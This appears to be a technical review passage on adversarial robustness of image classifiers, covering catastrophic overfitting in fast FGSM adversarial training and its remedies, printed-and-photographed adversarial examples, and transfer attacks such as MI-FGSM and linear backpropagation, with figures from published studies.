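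### Robustness that disappears within an epoch

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast Is Better Than Free* that FGSM training can produce a fairly robust network and then destroy that robustness within a single epoch (one pass through the training images). They named this catastrophic overfitting. The name is a little misleading, because the network loses its robustness on the training images as well as on new ones.

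Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed one such run, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and an epsilon of 8/255. Until about epoch 23, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so one step was nearly as good an attack as many. Then, within an epoch, three things happened:

- Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%.
- Accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.
- Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

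Accuracy under FGSM was then about as high as such networks reach on clean images, which looks a lot like label leaking. Anyone monitoring training with FGSM alone would have seen a sudden improvement.

The number of attack steps made a similar difference for the 28-layer CIFAR-10 networks on which Qin and colleagues measured the linearity error γ at 8/255. They also tested these networks with an attack that targets every wrong class:

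| Steps in training | γ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | about 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | about 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | about 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | about 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

Going from two steps to four greatly improves robustness, while going from four to sixteen adds almost nothing. But four steps aren't always necessary. At the same epsilon, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with two steps of ε/2 and kept 48.43% accuracy under PGD. They suggest that their networks stayed robust because their learning-rate schedule acted like early stopping and because they used ordinary sign steps, whereas Qin and colleagues used Adam.

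### Penalising the linearity error

Qin and colleagues proposed training the network to keep γ small, so that a short attack would be good enough. Their method, local linearity regularisation, rests on their bound that a perturbation r can change the loss by at most |g·r| + γ. This follows from the definition of γ, because the true change is the predicted change g·r plus an error no larger than γ. If training makes both terms small, no attack can raise the loss much. The training loss for each image is then

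L(x, y) + λγ + μ|g·r*|

where r* is the perturbation at which the search found the largest linearity error, and λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. (In practice, the first term also has a weight.) Finding r* still takes an iterative search, so this is a way to train with fewer steps rather than with none.

The two penalties overlap more than is apparent from the formula. Qin and colleagues show that, for the cross-entropy loss, |g·r| is at most √(2γ/p) if a quadratic approximation of the loss is exact, where p is the probability of the true label. With p = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, the predicted change can't exceed 0.47, and this limit halves when γ is divided by four. The limit exists because cross-entropy curves when the scores change a lot. This happened with logistic regression, where γ was 1.46 even though the score was exactly linear. A penalty on γ therefore also makes the network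 less steep, so a gain in robustness from it can't be credited to linearity alone. With only the γ penalty, a CIFAR-10 network kept 49.38% accuracy under the strongest attack, and adding the second penalty raised this to 51.13%.

The main comparison used 28-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. TRADES is another training method, which explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness. The weak attack is a 20-step FGSM, the strong one maximises a difference between scores, and the strongest does so for each wrong class in turn:

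| Training | Clean | Weak attack | Strong attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, published model | 87.25% | 48.89% | 45.92% | 44.54% |
| Adversarial training, retrained | 85.11% | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| TRADES, retrained | 87.40% | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| Linearity penalty | 86.83% | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

Accuracy fell by 3.1 points between the weak attack and the strongest for the model trained with the linearity penalty, and by 4.4 points for the published model. The retrained model is a fairer comparison because it has the same architecture and a similar training schedule, and it lost 8.0 points. It had the highest score in the table under the weak attack, so a tester who used only that attack would have picked the wrong network. TRADES lost only 2.2 points, so a smaller drop isn't unique to the linearity penalty.

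These CIFAR-10 networks were trained with ten attack steps, so they don't show that the linearity penalty works with fewer steps. With two steps, the penalty gave 44.50% accuracy under the strongest attack, where two-step adversarial training gave 0%. With one step, the penalty also failed, giving 1.6%, presumably because a single step is a poor way to find the worst linearity error.

The reduction in training time was clearest on ImageNet. At an epsilon of 4/255, training with two steps and the penalty gave 47.0% robust accuracy on the first 1,000 test images, compared with 39.7% for 30-step adversarial training. It took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 processor cores. The advantage disappeared at 16/255, where even with ten steps the penalty gave 6.1% robust accuracy and 51.2% clean accuracy, compared with 6.3% and 64.1% for adversarial training.

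Andriushchenko and Flammarion question how much of this progress came from the linearity penalty. Their plain two-step training used a smaller network and scored 48.43% on CIFAR-10, higher than two-step training with the penalty. The two results were measured with different attacks, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that the attacks differ too little to explain the gap.

### Whether a random start prevents the collapse

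Wong and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs much less computation. The attack starts from a uniformly random point in the ε-ball, takes one gradient-sign step of size 1.25ε and clips the result to the ball. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, this seemed to prevent the collapse without extra computation. They suggested that random starts helped by making the training examples more varied, because plain FGSM only produces corners of the ball.

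Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that explanation by removing the variety. They trained with ten-step PGD but moved every perturbation to a corner of the ball. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Evidently, training does not need examples from inside the ball, as long as the attack finds a good corner.

They proposed that the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. Suppose every gradient entry is positive. Each input value starts somewhere between −ε and ε, and adding 1.25ε puts it between 0.25ε and 2.25ε. Clipping then sets 62.5% of the values to ε and leaves the others spread evenly between 0.25ε and ε. The root mean square is 0.89ε, compared with ε for plain FGSM. Negative entries give the same result by symmetry. For a general step size α up to 2ε, the formula is

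√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

At 8/255, the perturbation is therefore about as long as an FGSM step of 7/255, and the linear approximation is better over a shorter distance. If this is what matters, then FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness should work equally well. With training stopped before any collapse, it did:

| Training at ε = 8/255 | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| FGSM, step of 8/255 | 36.35% |
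| FGSM, step of 7/255 | 45.35% |
| FGSM with a random start, step of 10/255 | 45.60% |

Making the perturbation 11% shorter can only delay the failure to a larger epsilon. Without early stopping, plain FGSM training worked up to an epsilon of 6/255, and random starts extended this to 9/255. At 10/255, robust accuracy was 0%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, training with random starts failed at 8/255. In a single ImageNet run at 6/255, the random start did worse than plain FGSM, with robust accuracy of 0.1% compared with 20.6%.

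### Penalising changes in the gradient's direction

If the collapse comes from gradients that turn too quickly, training can discourage the turning directly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's penalty, GradAlign, compares the gradient g at the image with the gradient g′ at one random point in the ball, and adds

λ(1 − cosine of the angle between g and g′)

to the training loss. It needs no iterative search, unlike the linearity penalty. But lowering it means differentiating through the gradients themselves, which made training about three times as slow as plain FGSM training.

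The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50 PGD steps with ten restarts, without early stopping. For PGD training, it also gives the number of gradients per update, relative to the two that FGSM training needs.

| Training | Cost | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with a random start | 1 | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | about 3 | 47.58% | 28.88% |
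| Two-step PGD | 1.5 | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| Ten-step PGD | 5.5 | 50.04% | 33.24% |

At 8/255, GradAlign is hard to justify because two-step PGD takes less compute and is slightly more accurate. At 16/255, two-step PGD collapsed in some runs, giving a standard deviation of 14 points, while GradAlign never collapsed. Under AutoAttack, GradAlign's accuracy fell to 44.54% at 8/255 and 20.56% at 16/255, and the random-start network's accuracy fell to 42.80% at 8/255. These drops are modest, which suggests that the penalty wasn't just making adversarial examples harder for PGD to find.

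One older penalty keeps the gradient short, and another, CURE, keeps the difference between two gradients short. At 8/255, both prevented the collapse, with robust accuracies of 46.69% and 47.25%, respectively. At 16/255, CURE still reached 25.38%, but results with the first penalty varied widely around 13.64%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think GradAlign does better because it doesn't depend on the gradient's length. This makes sense for training with FGSM, since the sign step doesn't depend on the length either.

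### More noise and no clipping

De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found a remedy that takes no more computation than plain FGSM training and does not fit the explanation based on short perturbations. Their method, N-FGSM, adds uniform noise of up to 2ε to each input value, then takes a full sign step of ε from the noisy image without clipping the result to the epsilon ball.

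With noise this strong, clipping would often cancel the step. Suppose epsilon is 8 grey levels and the noise raises a pixel by 12. If the gradient is positive, the step raises the pixel by another 8, to 20 above its original value, and clipping brings it back to 8 above. Clipping the noise alone would have given the same result, so the gradient had no effect. De Jorge and colleagues treat the noise as a change to the training image and start the attack from the changed image, so they see no reason to clip around the original.

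A pixel can move by up to 3ε in this scheme. If the noise and the gradient signs are unrelated, the root mean square perturbation is 1.53ε, compared with 0.89ε for the earlier random start. The gradient step is as long as in plain FGSM. Short perturbations can therefore help but are not necessary to avoid the collapse. De Jorge and colleagues found that the loss surface stayed smooth, much as it does with GradAlign, and suggest that strong noise regularises it indirectly. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, N-FGSM avoided the collapse at every ε they tried and matched or beat GradAlign with a third of the compute.

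A more recent comparison roughly agrees. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, reprints AutoAttack results from a benchmark that trained all methods for 100 epochs at 8/255. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and the figures after ± are standard deviations between runs:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
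| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 16.62 ± 0.54% | 14.87 ± 3.77% |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 16.33 ± 0.67% |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 25.37 ± 0.14% | 17.87 ± 0.19% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 18.79 ± 0.08% |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 19.77 ± 0.16% |

Plain FGSM doesn't score zero because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint that does best under PGD on validation images. The wide spread for random starts on CIFAR-10 may also explain why earlier papers disagree. De Jorge and colleagues report that random starts fail there at 8/255, while Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 45.10%. An epsilon of 8/255 is probably close enough to the limit that small differences in training decide the outcome.

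### Accounts from 2025 and 2026

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) looks for early signs of the collapse in individual training images. It calls an adversarial example abnormal if the attack's step lowered the loss instead of raising it. A few abnormal examples appear before the collapse, so the loss surface is already slightly distorted while the network still seems to be training normally. The thesis proposes a penalty that discourages these examples with negligible extra computation, and reports that it eliminates the collapse. In the benchmark that Pan uses, a version of this penalty combined with noise did well on CIFAR-10, scoring 47.38%. On Tiny-ImageNet it averaged 8.74% with a standard deviation of 11.65, so at least one run must have failed.

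Other remedies change the attack. According to *SORA*, some methods choose a separate step size for each image, and others start from perturbations saved earlier in training.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern that someone plants in training data so that a model gives a chosen label whenever the pattern appears. In this account, the network overfits to the one-step perturbation as if it were such a pattern. That would connect the collapse to label leaking, where the perturbation also reveals the label, and would explain why accuracy under FGSM rises so high.

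*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely forgotten the features that several classes share. The paper calls this forgetting an underlying mechanism of the collapse, but it compares networks before and after the collapse, so the forgetting could equally be a result of it.

Pan gives the most detailed account of the collapse itself. He trained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Every 100 batches, he saved the current weights and their exponential moving average, which mostly reflects the last 2,000 or so batches. Over the 100 batches in which the collapse happened, the current weights' accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights' accuracy under PGD stayed at 44–46% throughout.

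Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the FGSM examples along the way. The training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while robust accuracy fell by 69–77%. He concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so nothing corrects the drift.

This conclusion has two problems. First, the training protocol smooths the labels heavily, which by itself keeps the loss above about 1.44 for ten classes, and a network that assigns equal probabilities has a loss of 2.30. A change of 7.5% is between an eighth and a fifth of that range, so the path is less flat than it appears from the percentage. Second, in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs, the FGSM loss fell at the collapse, so the collapse reduced the loss that training minimizes.

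The second problem is that Pan's theory assumes a drift with no persistent direction, like a random walk. He says this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, where he made the measurements. Resetting the weights to their average didn't fix plain FGSM training either, leaving it at 38.34% under AutoAttack.

The reset worked better with a stronger training method, which also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and adversarial images. Pan reset the weights whenever PGD accuracy on validation images fell more than eight points below its best value. Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. With resets, none of the four collapsed, and their accuracy averaged 50.45%, level with multi-step training. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for multi-step PGD and 0.7 to 0.8 for the most robust of the faster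 one-step methods. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%. The method also scored well on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, but the reset never triggered, so those results provide no evidence about drift.

In his measurements, accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% after the collapse, although ten steps defeated the network. Three steps of that size can't reach the edge of the 8/255 ball, so passing a multi-step test with so few short steps doesn't show that a model is robust.

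### Cause, symptom or companion

Collapse requires lost linearity, so the two are not merely correlated. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, FGSM falls short of the highest loss in the ball by at most 2γ, where γ is the largest gap in the ball between the loss and its linear approximation. If PGD finds a loss that is higher by 4, γ must be at least 2. A network that resists FGSM but fails under PGD must therefore have a strongly curved loss, and the low alignment measured after a collapse is partly another measurement of that curvature.

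The timing is more informative. Pan measured the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions, a quantity that Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found closely tracks gradient alignment. It fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy dropped. Together with the early abnormal examples, this suggests a feedback loop. As the loss surface curves, FGSM examples become weaker, so the network trains on nearly clean images. Training then does less to keep it robust, which lets the surface curve further.

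Interventions mostly support a causal role for linearity in preventing collapse. GradAlign and the linearity penalty both prevent collapses that happen without them, though each also changes the network in other ways. N-FGSM has no linearity penalty, but the networks it protects still end up with smooth losses. The clearest exception is ELLE, a 2024 method that penalises nonlinearity directly. In Pan's table it averages 32.46% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25, so it must have failed badly in at least one run. The penalty may have been too weak to keep the loss linear in the failed runs, or linearity may not be enough, and the average score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

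None of this explains why the loss surface starts to curve. In a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the problem to one filter, which had turned into an edge detector that amplifies noise, so a small random change to the image switched many of its ReLU units on. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find such a filter in deep networks. Pan restored the parts of a collapsed ResNet-18 that had changed most, but this raised its accuracy under PGD only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for the healthy network.

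## Using the examples on another model or through a camera

An attacker who can't see a network's weights can make adversarial examples on a different network, the source, and try them on the target. An example transfers if it fools the target too. The attack that does best on the source often does worse on the target. A common explanation is that the first gradient points in a direction that raises the loss of many networks, while later steps follow curvature specific to the source.

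Suppose the source has the loss 2a + b − 2.2ab from the earlier example, with an epsilon of 1, and the target has the loss 2a + b. Both have the gradient (2, 1) at the original input, but only the source's loss is curved. FGSM moves to (1, 1), which raises the source's loss by 0.8 and the target's by 3. Iterative FGSM turns towards negative b and reaches the source's maximum at (1, −1), which raises the source's loss by 3.2 but the target's by only 1.

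This is only a hypothesis for real networks. If it is right, extra steps should reduce transfer, and the reduction should be smaller when the attack depends less on a single network.

### Through a printer and a phone

Putting a camera in front of the original network also changes the target, because printing and photographing alter the image before the network receives it. Kurakin and colleagues made examples for Inception v3 without allowing for the camera. They printed clean and adversarial images side by side on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. QR codes in the corners let a program straighten each photo and cut out the images. They took the photos by hand in normal indoor light and deliberately didn't control the angle or distance, since small changes in either might destroy a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values.

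The experiment used two sets of 102 images for each attack and epsilon. The average-case set was chosen at random. The prefiltered set contained only images that the network classified correctly when clean and misclassified with at least 80% confidence after the attack. This set represents an attacker who checks the digital files first and prints only the most promising examples.

Their main measure is the destruction rate. Call an image "fooled" if the network classifies the clean file correctly and the adversarial file wrongly. Then

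destruction rate = (fooled images that the network classifies correctly in the photo) / (all fooled images)

If an attack fools the network on 50 images and the network gets 20 of them right in the photos, the destruction rate is 40%. These are the rates for the network's first choice of label:

| Epsilon | FGSM, average | FGSM, prefiltered | Basic iterative, average | Basic iterative, prefiltered | Least-likely class, average | Least-likely class, prefiltered |
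|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.1% | 49.5% | 71.7% | 80.8% | 82.1% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 32.4% | 52.4% | 77.5% | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 14.6% | 52.1% | 64.7% | 86.3% | 88.9% |
| 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% | 40.4% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

FGSM examples survived most often at every epsilon. The average-case rates for FGSM and the basic iterative method are each based on only about 35 to 65 fooled images, so the small gap at an epsilon of 4 could be due to chance. The gaps in the prefiltered case are far too large to be explained by chance.

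Photographing the adversarial examples reversed the attacks' order of strength. On the digital files at an epsilon of 16, the least-likely-class method was the strongest of the three and FGSM the weakest. On the photos, the classifier's accuracy was 60.0% against the least-likely-class method, 49.0% against the basic iterative method and 36.4% against FGSM.

Prefiltering helped FGSM but made the iterative examples more fragile, which surprised Kurakin and colleagues. They suggest that iterative attacks often reach high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations" between pixels. Each step adjusts the pixels to suit the exact values left by the previous steps, so the final effect depends on a combination of many small changes. Printing and photographing alter those values and disrupt the combination. FGSM computes every change from a single gradient, so its effect depends less on a precise combination.

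Tests with simulated distortions, using 1,000 images and an epsilon of 16, fit this explanation. Changing the brightness or contrast leaves the pattern of a perturbation mostly intact, and it destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative examples. Blur, noise and JPEG compression disturb fine detail, and they destroyed up to 80–90% of the iterative examples. An attacker who planned for the camera could make more examples survive than these figures suggest, such as by averaging gradients over simulated photos, as expectation over transformation does.

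### Transfer between similar networks

In "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale", Kurakin and colleagues measured how adversarial examples transferred among four ImageNet networks. Two were copies of Inception v3 trained from different random weights, one was an Inception v3 with a smoother activation function, and one was an Inception v4. They attacked 1,000 images on each network with an epsilon of 16 grey levels.

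They defined the transfer rate as the share of images fooled on the source that the target also misclassified. They also reported the target's error rate on all 1,000 images, whether or not the attack had worked on the source. Averaged over the twelve pairs of different networks, the results for the first choice of label were:

| Attack | Error rate on the source | Transfer rate | Error rate on the target |
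|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62–70% | 54% | 51% |
| Basic iterative | 73–79% | 39% | 46% |
| Least-likely class | 99–100% | 12% | 31% |

The transfer rate exaggerates FGSM's advantage over the basic iterative method. FGSM fools the source on fewer images, and these are probably the easiest to fool, so the target is also likely to get them wrong. Across all images, the gap shrinks from 15 points to about 5. Such networks misclassify about 22% of clean images, so the least-likely-class examples raised the target's error rate only a little. FGSM's lead is clearer if an error is counted only when the true label is missing from the target's top five predictions. The target's average error rate was then 26% for FGSM and 17% for the basic iterative method.

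The least-likely-class method differs from FGSM in both its aim and its number of steps, but an earlier result helps separate their effects. When Tramèr and colleagues made examples by taking a single step towards the least likely label on Inception v4, an ordinary Inception v3 had an error rate of 43.8% on them. Examples made with many steps towards that label on Inception v4 gave the two copies of Inception v3 error rates of only 30% and 31%. The networks and images weren't identical, but the comparison suggests that the extra steps themselves reduced transfer.

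Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the source model's particular weights, though they did not test this. Under half of the successful basic iterative examples transferred from one copy of Inception v3 to the other, even though the two share an architecture. Whatever those examples exploited must have depended largely on how each copy happened to train.

### Momentum

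Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, changed the iterative attack so that each step also uses earlier gradients. Their momentum iterative FGSM (MI-FGSM) keeps a running total m, which starts at zero, and repeats two updates:

m ← μm + g/‖g‖₁

x_adv ← x_adv + α · sign(m)

Dividing each gradient g by the sum of its absolute entries stops one very large gradient from dominating the total. With μ = 0, the method is ordinary iterative FGSM. Transfer was best with μ around 1. When μ is exactly 1, m is the sum of all the scaled gradients so far.

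In the two-input example, four steps of 0.25 take iterative FGSM to (1, 0), where the source and the target both have a loss of 2. MI-FGSM ends at (1, 0.5), because the earlier gradients keep b rising for one more step after the source's gradient with respect to b has turned negative. The loss there is only 1.4 on the source but 2.5 on the target.

Dong and colleagues tested the attacks on four ordinarily trained ImageNet networks, with an epsilon of 16 grey levels and ten steps for the iterative attacks. They also attacked three of the networks at once, by averaging their scores, and tested the examples on the fourth. The average success rates were:

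| Attack | On the source | On another network, one source | On another network, three sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65.4% | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.5% | 24.2% | 57.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.5% | 52.4% | 78.8% |

With one source network, iterative FGSM transferred slightly worse than FGSM on average, although it did better on two of the twelve pairs. With three source networks, it transferred better than FGSM to every held-out network. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, because steps that have to raise the loss of all three networks can't depend much on curvature that only one of them has.

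With momentum added, the iterative attack (MI-FGSM) transferred almost twice as well as FGSM. This is hard to explain if the first gradient is the best guide to other networks, because momentum would then at most bring the iterative attack closer to FGSM's transfer rate. One gradient probably contains a lot of detail specific to the source model, and adding up gradients from several points averages some of it out.

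Dong and colleagues argue that momentum stabilises the direction of the attack and carries it past poor local maxima that other networks don't share. They found that momentum made consecutive updates more alike, but this is largely built into the method, because each update uses a running total of gradients and consecutive totals contain most of the same ones. They also offer a simpler explanation, that steadier directions make the perturbation larger in Euclidean distance. Since they set α to ε/N, a pixel whose direction reverses at any step can't reach the edge of the ball, so some of MI-FGSM's advantage may come from larger changes to the image.

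### What more steps do

The same problem affects their test of step count. As N increased from 1 to 10, iterative FGSM examples gradually transferred less often, while MI-FGSM examples kept transferring at a high rate. The decline could come from overfitting, smaller perturbations, or both.

Running ordinary PGD for more than ten steps seems neither to improve transfer much nor to make it steadily worse. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (Liu et al., 2026) tested examples made with 10, 20 and 40 steps on ten image classifiers, and the average success rates were 13.4%, 14.1% and 13.7%.

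Momentum attacks may be more sensitive to long runs than the early results suggested. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) runs momentum attacks for only ten steps, because they get worse with more, and runs attacks without momentum for 200. It also reports that stopping early can make many of the attacks without momentum look weaker than they are. A fair comparison therefore needs to test each attack at several step counts.

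### A more linear backward pass

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to linearity, arguing that networks trained on the same data resemble the same linear model and so make similar mistakes. Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tested this by making the source model more linear. They removed the ReLUs from the last two blocks of VGG-19, a CIFAR-10 classifier, and attacked the altered network. Removing the ReLUs made the network less accurate, so they also retrained it for different lengths of time.

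They then tried linear backpropagation, which needs no retraining. Like BPDA, it changes only the backward pass. It ignores the ReLUs in the later layers, so the gradient passes through inactive units that would normally block it. In networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input around it, the method also rescales the gradient so that the extra paths don't outweigh the skip connection.

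The next table gives the average success rates on three other CIFAR-10 networks, with an epsilon of 0.03:

| Gradient | FGSM | Iterative FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.6% | 63.7% |
| ReLUs removed, no retraining | 29.0% | 76.4% |
| ReLUs removed, best amount of retraining | 56.2% | 91.5% |
| Linear backpropagation | 57.1% | 91.2% |

On ImageNet, linear backpropagation also raised the average success rate of iterative FGSM against five other networks from 38.6% to 75.5%, with ResNet-50 as the source model and an epsilon of 0.05.

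The top row contradicts the idea that one-step examples always transfer better. Guo and colleagues ran iterative FGSM for 100 steps of 1/255, enough for a pixel to cross the ball several times, and its examples transferred much better than FGSM's. The dataset and networks also differ from those in the ImageNet tests, so the greater total step length may not be the only reason the results differ.

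Guo and colleagues consider the linear hypothesis partially verified. But if the source were already linear, with no later ReLU blocking any gradient, linear backpropagation would give the same gradient as the ordinary method, so the improvement depends on the source being nonlinear. It suggests that the pattern of inactive ReLUs at a given point is partly specific to the source, and that ignoring that pattern gives a direction that more networks share. This supports the idea that networks share a roughly linear tendency, but doesn't show that any of them is close to linear within the epsilon ball.

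Better optimisation may also explain some of the gain. Linear backpropagation raised the success rate of FGSM on VGG-19 itself, where no transfer is involved, from 66.7% to 92.5%. Li, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence*, study a two-layer network with random weights and assume that a best adversarial example exists. Averaged over the weights, a linear-backpropagation step points directly at that example, while the ordinary gradient has an extra term that changes its direction. They prove that, if the steps are small enough, linear backpropagation gets at least as close to the example on average as the ordinary gradient does after any number of steps. The proof uses a squared loss and omits the sign function that FGSM applies to the gradient, so it only suggests why the method helps on trained networks.

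### A comparison on equal settings

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred transfer attacks. For most untargeted attacks, they made the examples on a ResNet-50 from 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with an epsilon of 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255. They tested these examples on the source, seven other undefended networks (four of them vision transformers) and five defences. The table gives average error rates for a few of the attacks:

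| Attack | On the source | Seven other networks | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.6% | 19.6% | 24.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| Linear backpropagation with momentum | 100% | 48.5% | 33.2% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 86.7% | 60.3% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 96.5% | 82.0% |

Under these settings, iterative FGSM is still the stronger of the two basic attacks on the source model and the weaker elsewhere. But the best recent attacks are also iterative, and they fool the source almost every time. MEF searches for regions where the loss stays high even at the worst nearby points, and OPS combines gradients from many randomly transformed and perturbed copies of the image. An attack can therefore have high success on the source and still transfer well. These results fit the idea that using several gradients removes details specific to the source,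 although neither attack isolates that effect.

The settings are equal in epsilon and number of steps, but not in computation. An attack that computes many gradients per step can take far longer than iterative FGSM with the same ten steps, and Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much computation an attack uses. They found that several newer gradient attacks did worse than an older one that should have been their baseline. They also recommend saving examples as ordinary image files before testing transfer, because an attacker usually has to submit a file.
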